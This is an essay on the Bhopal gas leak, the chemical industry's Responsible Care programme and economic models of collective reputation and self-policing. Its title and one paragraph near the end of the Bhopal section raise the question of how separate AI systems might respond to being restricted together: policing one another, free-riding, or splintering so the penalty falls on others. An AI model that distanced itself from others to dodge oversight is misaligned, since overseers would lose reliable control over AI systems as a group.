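# Shared industry reputation and self-policing after Bhopal, and what they suggest about misaligned AIs

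## The Bhopal disaster and the founding of Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's programme of self-regulation. Member companies promise to follow its principles and management codes on safety, health and pollution, which go beyond their legal obligations. The Canadian producers' association started it, the US association adopted it in the late 1980s, and by 2006 associations in 52 countries ran some version of it. Competing companies set it up together because they had come to believe that the public judged them as a group, so that a disaster at one plant harmed them all. Economists and management scholars have since used the programme as a test case for the general problem of the *collective penalty*, a loss that falls on every member of a group because of what one member did. Industry executives most often name the gas leak at Bhopal as the programme's origin.

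### The night of 2 to 3 December 1984

Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the US company Union Carbide, made a pesticide called Sevin at a plant in Bhopal, an Indian city of about a million people. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) recounts that the site was zoned for light industry and that the authorities at first approved the plant only for mixing pesticides from ready-made ingredients. Competition later pushed the company to make the ingredients itself, including methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. By 1984 demand had dropped and the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July the local managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale. No buyer came forward, so the plant kept operating, with safety equipment and procedures far below the standard of its sister plant in Institute, West Virginia.

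At 11 p.m. on 2 December an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure in a storage tank. About a ton of water, meant for cleaning pipes, had run into forty tons of methyl isocyanate, apparently through a faulty valve, and the mixture was heating up. Staff had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit for use elsewhere in the plant. The scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas had been off for three weeks, and the flare that should have burned it had been out of service for three months. At about 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way. Most of the people killed by the gas were in the slum beside the plant, and hospital staff did not know exactly which gas had injured their patients.

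There is no agreed count of the dead. The official figure for immediate deaths is 2,259, while Broughton puts it at about 3,800. Estimates for the first few days run as high as 10,000, and estimates of premature deaths over the next two decades range from 15,000 to 20,000. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (2023), a study of children born to survivors, gives up to 30,000 deaths in the region. The figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. The long-run totals are the least certain, since many of the exposed left the city for good and researchers lost track of them. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, a sum based partly on the disputed claim that only 3,000 people had died. By October 2003 the relief department had compensated the families of 15,310 people who died, at an average of about $2,200 per family.

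### How the blame spread

Union Carbide first tried to shift responsibility onto its Indian subsidiary, then proposed sabotage theories that many independent sources disputed. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, also shifted blame onto the industry, telling the trade press, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." The remark was convenient for him, but his competitors agreed with it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects similar statements from the period, including one from Dave Buzzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, who recalled that Bhopal had taught everybody that even the best performer would suffer from another company's accident.

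Buzzelli had seen some evidence for this earlier, as president of Dow's Canadian arm. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey from the early 1980s in which Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres viewed Dow differently from the chemical industry as a whole, but people farther away viewed the two the same way, and Dow's own conduct hardly affected their opinion of it.

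US polls showed the same pattern on a larger scale. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Except for those who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one company from another. In a separate US poll from 1990, cited in *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), only the tobacco industry rated lower. Bhopal cannot account for the whole decline, because the figures start four years before the leak and the same decade brought the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill and growing alarm about Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood on buried chemical waste. But the polls do support the narrower point that mattered to the companies, that public distrust extended to the industry as a whole.

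Insurers also reacted to the industry as a whole, although the evidence is thinner. A broker said in 1985 that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", and that they now saw another Bhopal in any operation involving chemicals, even one that posed no hazard to the public. This is one broker's description of reluctance at a time when underwriters were already growing more cautious, and it is far from enough to show that insurers withdrew cover from chemical companies in general.

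The legal response is much better documented. Shortly after Bhopal, Union Carbide's plant in Institute also released toxic gas, and Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, credits the two leaks with turning American attention to sudden chemical releases at home. In October 1986 President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act required companies to report what hazardous materials they held to local committees, which were to draw up emergency plans, but it did not order companies to reduce particular risks. It also led to a public register of toxic emissions, the Toxics Release Inventory, which from 1987 covered plants with ten or more employees that handled listed chemicals above a threshold amount. Newspapers could now publish each company's emissions. Gunningham attributes 44% of the national total of releases to the chemical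 industry, about three times the share of the next industry. In principle, the register also let outsiders tell clean plants from dirty ones.

### From Canada to the United States

The first Responsible Care text predates Bhopal. In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of policy under that name. A dozen members signed it in 1983. When the association asked the others to sign, several refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard of proper care after an accident. A poll in 1984 revealed wide distrust of the industry, and the Bhopal disaster followed in December. Moffet and colleagues say that the poll and the disaster together led the association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership that same year.

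The Canadians then turned their one-page statement of good intentions into rules. Task forces of company experts drafted a code for each stage in a chemical's life and took the drafts to a panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates. A typical code went through six or seven drafts. The six final codes contained 152 elements.

In 1988, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care timeline*, the Canadian association presented Responsible Care to its US counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). The CMA's roughly 180 members held more than 90% of US capacity for basic industrial chemicals. Its board considered the proposal on 13 September 1988, and the minutes are in the CMA's *Board of Directors Agenda* (1988). Paul Oreffice of Dow presented it on behalf of the Public Perception Committee, whose name suggests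 that the motive was to improve the industry's public image. The association's lawyers advised that the liability risks were manageable. The directors approved the programme unanimously and gave it $250,000 and three staff for the rest of the financial year. At the same meeting, they were considering $300,000 for an epidemiology information centre.

Another item on the agenda helps explain the programme's form. The first company reports under the new disclosure law had just come out, and the board discussed how to reduce the reported releases. In summing up, the chairman recommended letting each company or plant set its own goals rather than setting numerical targets for the whole industry, and suggested that a Responsible Care code might be the best way to do this.

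Some accounts date the American programme to 1988 and others to 1989, and both dates have a basis. The board voted in September 1988. On 30 October 1988 the members changed the bylaws to make participation an obligation of membership, according to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1991-1992 Directory* (1991). The first code followed on 6 November 1989. King and Lenox give October 1989 as the date of creation, shortly before the first code. Barnett and King count participation as a condition of membership from 1990 onward, which is reasonable in practice, since for the first year members had agreed to principles but had no code to carry out.

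### What the original US rules required

Each member company pledged to follow ten guiding principles, which included responding to community concerns, reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public, advising customers on safe use, and helping to clean up the results of past dumping. The tenth principle committed members to sharing experience with other companies and offering them assistance. None of the principles required a company to monitor other members or report their failings.

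Below the principles came six codes of management practice, with more than 100 practices between them.

| Code | Date of CMA board adoption | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Community Awareness and Emergency Response | 6 November 1989 | Emergency plans and regular dialogue with neighbours |
| Pollution Prevention | 6 April 1990 (first part) | Continuing cuts in waste and emissions |
| Process Safety | 11 September 1990 | Prevention of fires, explosions and accidental releases |
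| Distribution | 5 November 1990 | Safer transport and storage |
| Employee Health and Safety | Planned for January 1992 | Protection of workers and visitors on site |
| Product Stewardship | Planned for April 1992 | Care for products from design to disposal |

The code aimed most directly at preventing another Bhopal was the third, and it came almost six years after the leak. The first covered emergency planning and communication with nearby residents.

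King and Lenox point out that the codes set standards for what companies put in but not for the results. The pollution code called for ongoing waste reductions but didn't specify an amount. A firm could meet it by redesigning a production line, giving up a solvent, or using less paper in its offices.

The CMA enforced the programme lightly. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside checks. Its stated policy was to expel companies that persistently broke with the programme, but by 2000 it had expelled none for failing to meet the requirements and had only begun to contact the slowest members and offer them help. One CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors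 may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. It relied instead on meetings where members compared progress, and on the embarrassment of those who had fallen behind.

The Canadian programme was stricter. It required internal audits from 1993 and introduced outside verification in 1994. The association also asked one member to leave for not carrying out the public outreach requirements.

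### Later changes

The US rules tightened slowly. From 1994 members had to report accident and emissions figures to the association, which renamed itself the American Chemistry Council (ACC) in 2000. During the 1990s the association also offered voluntary reviews by peers, and more than 60% of members took part. Outside input may have weakened in the meantime. The original design included a public advisory panel, but *Environmental Ethics*, a page on a critic's personal website, reports that the association abolished it in 2000 and its short-lived successor in 2006.

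The largest change came in 2002, when the ACC board voted to make certification by outside auditors mandatory. Debra Phillips, who then ran the programme at the ACC, gave the reasons in the magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006. The ACC estimated that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what regulation required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. Performance had levelled off in some areas. The programme also had little recognition or support outside the industry, which had led to calls for independent oversight. Members argued hard over the proposal before the majority went ahead with it. Some feared that a programme about ethics would turn into paperwork, some doubted that management systems improved anything, and the industry was in a downturn and did not want to pay for another audit.

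Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) date the certification requirement from 2005, so studies that use earlier data describe a programme without mandatory outside checks. Since 2007 the American Chemistry Council has also had its members publish figures for each company, which makes it easier for outsiders to tell members apart. The Council added a product safety code in 2013 and further measures of emissions and water use in 2024.

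Participation in Responsible Care was still a condition of membership in the American Chemistry Council (ACC) in 2026. The council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) reports that more than 150 manufacturing members provided data in 2024. Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (December 2025) counts nearly 1,200 member plants that must be audited, and its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. If the number of plants had stayed constant, that would be roughly two audits per plant in about two decades. The council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (July 2026) reports a third straight year of record-low injury rates among members' employees and a fall of more than 26% since 2017. These are the council's own figures,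 and a falling injury rate does not by itself show that membership caused the fall.

### Shared goods and the temptation to let others pay

Three terms from economics describe the companies' position. A *public good*, such as street lighting, is something nobody can stop others from using, and one person's use doesn't leave less for everyone else. A *common-pool resource*, such as a lake where anyone in the village can fish, is equally hard to keep people out of, but each fish a household takes leaves fewer for the others. *Free-riding* means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it, like a flatmate who enjoys a clean kitchen but never washes up.

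Chemical companies share a reputation. When the public trusts the industry, every company gains, including those that spent nothing on earning the trust, but a single careless company can ruin it for the rest. Companies are therefore tempted to free-ride, since one that installs better safety equipment pays the full cost and shares the goodwill with its competitors. Gunningham adds that this temptation varies between companies. Large multinationals depend heavily on their public image and had strong reasons to back Responsible Care, while the interests of small and medium-sized firms often diverged from theirs.

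As Barnett and King recount, influential work in the 1960s by the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin suggested that voluntary agreements to protect something shared would collapse, because each party does better by defecting. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had protected shared fisheries, forests and groundwater themselves. They succeeded when users could negotiate common rules, observe whether others kept them, and enforce them. Companies in the original Responsible Care could negotiate common rules, but the program relied mainly on their own reports to monitor compliance and on embarrassment to enforce it.

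Some executives nevertheless expected the shared danger to make companies police one another. The head of Du Pont in Australia told an industry conference in 1993 that chemical companies had an obligation to keep one another safe and accountable. But a company that fears another Bhopal could instead leave the expense of prevention to its larger competitors, or try to convince the public that it is a different sort of company. It is an open question how parties respond when outsiders penalise them together, whether they are chemical companies or separate AI systems that people might restrict all at once after one of them misbehaves. They might watch and press one another so that failures become rarer, or free-ride on those that do. They might also splinter, leaving the group or distinguishing themselves from it so that the penalty falls on others.

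## Theory: how one firm's failure becomes every firm's loss

A chemical company can lose customers, permits or share value because of an accident at another company's plant. Economists' main explanation is that outsiders see little of what goes on inside any one company, so they judge it partly by the conduct of similar companies.

### Tirole's model of collective reputation

The economist Jean Tirole was probably the first to model this idea formally. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993), a working paper that became a journal article in 1996, treats a group's reputation as a reflection of its members' average past behaviour. Such a reputation matters only when outsiders see individual behaviour imperfectly. Members would have no selfish reason to behave well if outsiders saw none of their behaviour, while outsiders who saw all of it could judge each member on his own record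 and ignore the group.

His main example is corruption. In each period a buyer meets a supplier and chooses which of two jobs to give him. One is valuable but goes badly wrong if he cheats, and the other is worth less but is less exposed to cheating. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when it pays. The buyer can't see which type she has met, and she may or may not find out if he has cheated before. A clean record therefore means either that he is honest or that his past cheating has not come to light. She uses what she knows about suppliers in general to judge which is more likely.

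An opportunist weighs a gain now against worse jobs later. Let G be his extra gain from cheating in any period, x the chance that a later buyer discovers his past, and B and b what the better and the worse job are worth to him. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to the next period compared with this one. In the simplest version of the model he stays honest if

G < δx(B − b).

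This assumes that buyers reward a clean record with the better job. If buyers trust nobody, a clean record earns nothing, so people may as well cheat, and the buyers are then right to distrust them. The same population can therefore settle into either an honest state or a corrupt one.

The two states can be far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of suppliers never cheat, 20% always cheat and 60% are opportunists, that newcomers replace 5% of all suppliers each period, and that a buyer has a 50% chance of discovering past cheating. A supplier whose visible record is clean will then deal honestly with a probability of 88% in the honest state, but only 32% in the corrupt state.

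Tirole then supposes that the honest state suffers a single bad period, in which cheating becomes so profitable that everyone cheats. When conditions return to normal, the opportunists who cheated keep cheating, since their pasts already count against them and further cheating won't hurt them more. The newcomers have done nothing wrong, but buyers can't tell them from old cheats who escaped detection. With the numbers above, a buyer who wants at least even odds would refuse to trust a clean record for five periods, even if every opportunist among the newcomers stayed honest throughout. A newcomer who is impatient enough won't wait that long, so he cheats too, and the next newcomers face the same suspicion. The group stays corrupt long after the original offenders have left, and Tirole describes the later generations as suffering from the "original sin" of their elders. Yet a one-period crackdown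 may fail to restore honesty. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example and doesn't claim that it holds in general.

Tirole applied the model to officials and to workers within a firm. As Barnett and King explain, management scholars later extended the reasoning to firms within an industry, but part of it fits less well there. In the model, newcomers inherit the group's bad reputation only because buyers don't know who is new, whereas a chemical company's founding date is public. Tirole says that this assumption shouldn't be taken too literally, and that it stands for a buyer's ignorance of how many chances a supplier has had to cheat. Even so, a company founded in 1990 could at least point out that it had no plants in 1984, while Tirole's newcomers have no way to show that they are new.

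The point about incentives carries over more easily. A good record is worth more to a member of a trusted group than to a member of a distrusted one, so a bad shared reputation can weaken the motive to behave well just when the group most needs it. A later paper, *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017), shows that sharing a reputation can also strengthen that motive. It compares two firms that sell under separate brands with two that share one. Under a shared brand, customers don't know which firm made a bad product, so each firm gains less from its own effort and is tempted to rely on the other's. But a firm with an excellent name of its own can get away with less effort for a while. A shared record is too noisy for any reputation to become that good, which can keep both firms working. This second effect outweighs the first if the firms care mostly about the near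 future.

### The reputation commons

The term *reputation commons* comes from Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett's 2002 book chapter *Strategic responses to the reputation commons problem*, and grew out of an attempt to make sense of self-regulation and pollution. A reputation commons exists when observers can't judge a firm independently of its rivals, so one firm's actions change how they judge another firm or the whole industry. Part of the harm from a failure then falls on firms that had nothing to do with it.

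Firms can also share a fate even when outsiders know who did what, because outsiders may find it easier to treat all the firms alike. Barnett and King give the example of US water pollution rules, which often set one guideline for a whole industry because a common policy is easier to run and leaves officials less room for favours. A regulator may know which plants are clean and still hold them to the same rule as the dirty ones.

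By contrast, the Superfund programme, which pays for cleaning up toxic waste dumps in the United States, charged a fee to all chemical producers because the government couldn't establish which firms had contributed to the dumps. Better records would have helped the careful companies there, but would do little for a clean plant under an industry-wide water rule. A firm that wants to escape a collective penalty therefore needs to know why the penalty is collective, because proof of good conduct can help when regulators don't know who is at fault, but not when they treat all firms alike for convenience.

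Campaigns against single companies are harder to classify. In the 1990s, activists angry about working conditions targeted Starbucks, Nike and Kathie Lee Gifford's clothing line, although conditions at their suppliers were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers, and in some cases better. Barnett and King count this as a shared danger because any firm could be next when activists choose targets arbitrarily. But each campaign mostly hurts the firm it names, so firms share the risk of being targeted more than they share the penalty.

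Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons why observers lump firms together. First, firms in one industry use similar materials, technology and management, so what happens at one may well be a clue to the others. Second, telling firms apart takes expertise and money, especially when the evidence is in another country or language. Third, people remember extremes, and psychologists have found that striking acts by a few members weigh too heavily in observers' impression of a whole group. After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one market research firm's index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%.

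Yue and Ingram also describe how firms can gain from a rival's trouble. When one US state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states, presumably because they could now supply its drinkers. The number of breweries in a state fell only when many of its neighbours had passed bans, as brewing itself lost legitimacy. Because a rival's trouble can bring other firms both business and blame, the net effect on them could be positive or negative.

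### What one accident reveals about other firms

When firms really are alike, it can be quite reasonable to think worse of all of them after one accident. Suppose an observer believes there is a 10% chance that the whole industry is careless and a 90% chance that the whole industry is careful. A careful firm has a 2% chance of an accident in a given year, and a careless one has a 20% chance. Before anything happens, the observer expects each firm to have an accident with a probability of

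0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%.

Then one firm has an accident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the industry is careless:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.038 ≈ 53%.

The expected accident rate at every other firm is now 0.53 × 20% + 0.47 × 2%, or about 11.5%. It has tripled, although nothing at those firms has changed and the observer has made no mistake. An insurer who reasoned this way would have good reason to raise everyone's premiums.

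The result depends on the belief that firms are careful or careless together. If the observer knows that each firm's care is independent of the others', the accident raises the probability that the firm that had it is careless from 10% to 53%, but every other firm's chance of an accident stays at 3.8%. If the observer thinks care is equally likely to be common to the industry or independent, the other firms' chance rises to about 7.6%, halfway between the figures for those two cases.

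So how much Bhopal counted against Union Carbide's competitors depended on how similar they were to Union Carbide. The public knew whose plant had leaked, but not whether other companies also ran half-idle plants with the refrigeration drained and the flare out of service, or whether this was one company's neglect of a site it was trying to sell. The later leak at Institute was also from a Union Carbide plant, and a careful observer would have held it against that company much more than against Dow.

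The calculation also leaves out the firms that had no accident. Suppose the industry has ten firms and the observer sees that the other nine had no accident that year. If all ten were careless, the chance of this would be about 13%, so it counts strongly in the industry's favour. The probability that the industry is careless is then only 15%, and the expected accident rate at the other firms is 4.7%, barely above the starting rate.

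This defence is much weaker for rare disasters. If both accident rates are a hundred times lower, a careful firm has a 0.02% yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless one 0.2%. Nine firms' safe records are then almost no evidence that the industry is careful, because even careless firms nearly always get through a year. One catastrophe raises the probability that the industry is careless to 52%, about as high as if the observer had ignored the other nine firms. An industry can recover its reputation after frequent small accidents by pointing to all the plants that didn't have one, but after a disaster like Bhopal that won't work without many years of safe operation.

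### Lenox's table of outsiders' responses

The observer in this example knows a lot about the industry, including how much more likely a careless firm is to have an accident. Most real outsiders know less, and what they don't know can vary. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) distinguishes the ability to assess how well a firm performs from the ability to tell it apart from its competitors, and labels each combination of having or lacking them.

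| | Outsiders can't assess a firm's performance well | Outsiders can assess a firm's performance well |
|---|---|---|
| **They can tell competitors apart** | Simplistic but targeted | Informed and precise |
| **They can't tell competitors apart** | Arbitrary and capricious | Ambivalent (or worse) |

In the "informed and precise" case there is no reputation commons. Activists can target polluters and spare or even reward clean firms, so each firm has its own reasons to cut pollution. Lenox thinks real industries are usually closer to "arbitrary and capricious". Reliable measures of environmental performance are scarce and hard to compare, so activists tend to attack firms for being large and visible, whether or not they are among the worst polluters.

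The "ambivalent (or worse)" case is the least obvious. If one clean company publishes detailed emissions figures and its competitors publish nothing, outsiders can assess that company but have nothing to compare it with. At best they ignore the figures, and at worst they go after the company because it is the only one they can examine closely. Yue and Ingram also report that activists are more likely to target firms with high standards because those firms are more likely to give in. Both points help explain why a good company can't easily escape its industry's bad reputation by being open.

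Lenox doesn't spell out the "simplistic but targeted" case. A newspaper ranking of companies by total emissions would fit it, because readers can see which company comes top without knowing whether it is careless or just big. The Toxics Release Inventory made such rankings possible. Lenox treats the inventory as one way for a government to get rid of the commons, by letting outsiders punish polluters directly. If he is right, people should have started to judge chemical companies separately once newspapers could print the numbers. But the table deals only with information. It leaves out a regulator who can assess every firm and tell them all apart but imposes one rule on them anyway, in which case disclosure wouldn't change much.

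### Whether a reputation is a common-pool resource

Some researchers treat a shared reputation as a literal commons, like a fishery or a pasture. Megyesi and Mike (2016), in *Organising collective reputation*, argue that it has the structure of a common-pool resource. They studied two groups of Hungarian winemakers who had set up quality checks to protect their joint name, and concluded that such groups can learn from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared natural resources. The comparison holds only if using a reputation depletes it and it is hard to stop anyone from using it.

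The best argument that firms can use up a reputation comes from agricultural economics. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2003) models the reputation of a regional speciality as a stock, like the fish in a lake, that producers draw on when customers can't trace a product to its maker. A grower who ships poor apples saves money and still gets the price that the region's good name commands, but each bad apple lowers that price a little for everybody. Each grower ignores the loss to the others, so together they deplete the stock too fast. The revised paper, Winfree and McCluskey (2005), applies the analysis to apples from Washington State and supports minimum quality standards. According to Neeman and colleagues, it attributes part of the decline in the quality of those apples in the 1990s to the large number of growers.

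Even in this model, the damage comes from bad apples. A grower can sell any number of good ones under the Washington name without weakening it, and may strengthen it. By contrast, even an honest fisherman takes fish out of the lake, and the stock can collapse though nobody has done anything worse than fish a little more than last year. Extra members can even help a shared reputation. Yue and Ingram note that in a young industry each additional firm makes the business look more normal, which helps the others, whereas another boat on a crowded lake helps only its owner.

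Some shared names are easier to restrict than others. Champagne is a protected label, and Fleckinger (2024) counts over 16,000 small growers and 300 Champagne houses that share it. Winemakers elsewhere can't legally use it, so the label is closer to the property of a very large club. By contrast, the public considers any company that makes chemicals part of "the chemical industry", and no competitor can expel it. Responsible Care is somewhere in between. The trade association can expel a company from the programme, but the company can go on making chemicals, and if its plant leaks, the neighbours are unlikely to distinguish between a former member and a current one.

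For disasters, industry reputation may be better described as a "weak link" good, meaning that the least careful contributor sets the level for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall does for the town behind it. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, Fauchart and Cowan's study of the European chlorine industry, starts from the theory of public goods and argues that industry reputation is more and more often a good of this kind. Dow's Dave Buzzelli drew the same lesson from Bhopal. In a fishery, a few restrained boats leave more fish in the water even if the others don't hold back, but ten excellent chemical companies do little for their industry's reputation if an eleventh has a disaster like Bhopal. The label exaggerates somewhat, since the inference example shows that a good record elsewhere can limit the damage when accidents are common enough for that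 record to be informative.

Reputations and fisheries recover differently, and this is the difference that matters most for self-policing. Barnett and King observe that firms can damage an industry's reputation but can't physically deplete it as boats deplete a fish stock. A fish stock recovers when people fish less, whether or not anyone is watching, but a reputation is a set of beliefs, which can recover for reasons unrelated to the facts. Yue and Ingram cite critics of self-regulation who complain that an industry can improve its reputation by impressing outsiders while its members carry on as before. An advertising campaign may well restore some trust, and it is often cheaper than rebuilding plants, as is hiding failures. A company could also spend heavily on safety and, as Dow Canada's survey suggested, see no change in its reputation beyond its immediate neighbours.

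## Theory: when members police, free-ride, break away or conceal

Whether companies prevent accidents, leave prevention to others or merely look after their image depends largely on who pays for each course and who gains from it. A made-up industry of 20 identical firms can show how each response arises. Each firm has a 20% chance of an accident in a given year. An accident costs the firm that has it $20 million and each of the other 19 firms $2 million, because outsiders blame the whole industry. A firm can spend $3 million a year on a precaution that halves its own chance of an accident to 10%.

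### Why every firm skips the precaution

The precaution saves the firm that takes it an average of 0.10 × 20 = 2 a year, and saves the other 19 firms a total of 0.10 × 2 × 19 = 3.8. The industry therefore gains 5.8 at a cost of 3, but the firm that pays gets back only 2, so it does better without the precaution, whatever the others do. If all 20 firms skip the precaution, each loses 4 a year from its own accidents and 7.6 from other firms' accidents, or 11.6 in total. If all 20 took it, each would lose 2 + 3.8 and pay 3, or 8.8 in total, which is 2.8 less.

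*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known account of this trap. On a pasture open to all, each herdsman keeps the proceeds of an extra animal but shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herdsmen keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought pollution worked the same way in reverse, since a polluter puts something into the commons and bears only a share of the harm. An unsafe chemical plant resembles his polluter, because skipping the precaution saves the firm 3 and costs it 2, while its competitors bear most of the damage.

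Hardin didn't trust appeals to conscience. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Taxes are an example: people grumble about them but accept them because voluntary taxes would favour the unscrupulous. The 20 firms should likewise be willing to vote for a rule that forced the precaution on all of them. Even if enforcement cost each firm 1 a year, each would still be 1.8 better off.

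Mancur Olson made a similar argument three years before Hardin, with exceptions for small groups and for groups that can coerce their members, as Ostrom recounts in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000). In a small group, or one with a dominant member, somebody may gain enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. King and Lenox apply this to Du Pont, which they think had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gained from joining Responsible Care whatever other companies did.

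The example gives the same result. Suppose one company owns several of the 20 plants, and the spillover of 2 falls on each plant. A precaution at one of its plants saves the company 2 there and 0.2 at each of its other plants. With six plants the company breaks even, and with seven it saves slightly more than it spends. A company with seven plants will therefore make all of them safer, and the owners of the other 13 will benefit for free.

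### Policing has a free-rider problem of its own

A collective penalty seems to encourage self-policing, because a firm that suffers from another firm's accidents has a reason to watch that firm. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023), an article on collective punishment, finds only a few earlier works on using collective liability as a policy. Those works favour it because it makes group members monitor each other before an offence and give up information about the culprit afterwards. The article criticises this literature for being mostly informal and largely ignoring the drawbacks.

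Suppose a firm can make a neighbour take the precaution by spending 1 a year on inspecting its plant, pestering its managers or subsidising the work. (A subsidy would have to be at least 1, since the precaution costs the neighbour 3 and returns only 2.) The neighbour's 19 rivals together gain 3.8 from the precaution, but each gains only 0.10 × 2 = 0.2, so none will spend the 1 itself. Each would rather another firm did the policing. Social scientists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*, because enforcing a rule that benefits everyone also benefits those who don't help enforce it.

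Firms could still have reason to police in two cases. Six rivals could split the cost, with each paying about 0.17 and gaining 0.2, provided they trusted each other to keep paying. Or one firm might have unusually much to lose, perhaps because the public knows its name or because it needs permits for a new plant. If that firm faces a spillover of 12 from each accident elsewhere, it gains 1.2 from each neighbour it makes safer. It would then police alone, since policing all 19 neighbours would cost it 19 and save it 22.8.

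This firm still has no reason to take the precaution itself. If an accident at its own plant costs it 20, the same as an accident at any other plant, the precaution still costs 3 and returns 2. Because policing costs only 1, the firm does best by making every other firm safe while staying unsafe itself. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, analysed such systems and concluded that cooperation in sanctioning others can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the activity itself. He suggested that this kind of hypocrisy may help collective action get started.

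People often police each other more than this arithmetic implies. Ostrom reviews many experiments in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. In a typical version, a contribution of 10 pays 5 to every player, including the contributor, so a group of ten receives 50 in total while the contributor loses 5. Players contribute 40 to 60% of their money in the first round, although purely selfish players would contribute nothing. They then contribute less as they see others holding back. When the rules allow it, they also spend their own money to punish those who contribute too little, even in the final round, when they can no longer gain from it. Ostrom concludes that some people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute as long as enough others do, and some are "willing punishers".

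It is less clear that companies behave like this. A person may punish a cheat out of anger, but a manager has to justify the expense. Lenox expects altruism among managers to be rare, because shareholders may remove those who sacrifice profit or their companies may lose out to cheaper rivals. On his view, the sums in the example describe firms better than people. But policing needn't always be expensive. King and Lenox describe a rival view that embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice can control members' behaviour without formal penalties. An awkward question at a meeting that firms hold anyway costs almost nothing. If it costs less than 0.2, any single rival has reason to ask it, and it changes the offender's behaviour if the offender would give up more than 1 to avoid the embarrassment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much executives mind being embarrassed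 in front of each other.

### Ostrom's conditions for successful self-government

Hardin and Olson both underestimated how often groups build the coercion they need. The communities that Ostrom studied all spent effort on watching and punishing one another, and she identified eight features that long-lived arrangements of this kind tend to have:

1. Clear boundaries show who belongs.
2. Rules suit local conditions and share out costs in proportion to benefits.
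3. Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises their right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small groups work inside bigger ones.

Several of these lower the cost of policing. Members who hire a monitor together share the cost, so they don't have to wait for one member to bear all of it. In the example, a fee of 0.05 from each of the 20 firms would pay for policing one plant, and a fee of 1 from each would pay for policing every plant. A small first penalty may not outweigh the gain from cheating, but Ostrom thinks it still gives members useful information. The offender learns that others noticed, and the others learn that somebody is checking, so conditional cooperators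 can keep cooperating without fearing that they are fools to do so.

Ostrom cites a study of 48 irrigation systems in India, which found that farmers maintained the canals less well where they thought a local elite had made the rules. Small competitors could be similarly reluctant to follow an industry code that Dow and Du Pont wrote for them.

The original Responsible Care fell short of this list's standards on monitors and graduated penalties, and its boundary left out many companies that the public grouped with its members.

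### Why firms can't punish each other much

Traditional communities could punish offenders harshly. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys from the traps of those who overfished, and eleventh-century Maghribi traders in the Mediterranean who ostracised members for breaking their commercial code. Companies can't legally destroy a competitor's property. Antitrust law also forbids them to boycott a competitor together or to raise its prices, and even fines are likely to worry antitrust authorities. These limits have a good reason, since a cartel could use the same punishments against a member that sold too cheaply.

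The remaining penalties are ones the offender accepts, and it can avoid them by leaving, so a voluntary association can't take away more than membership is worth. Suppose members get benefits worth 2 a year that outsiders don't, and a member who promises to take the precaution but skips it saves 1. If the association expels cheats, a cheat can expect to lose more than it saves once the chance of getting caught exceeds 50%. If membership is worth less than 1, a member gains by cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

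A better industry reputation also helps companies that don't join. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on the chemical industry to test whether firms took part in self-regulation for members-only benefits or to keep a generally useful institution going. The evidence fitted the second motive better. This is to the participating firms' credit, but it suggests expulsion was a weak threat, because an expelled company would have kept most of the benefit.

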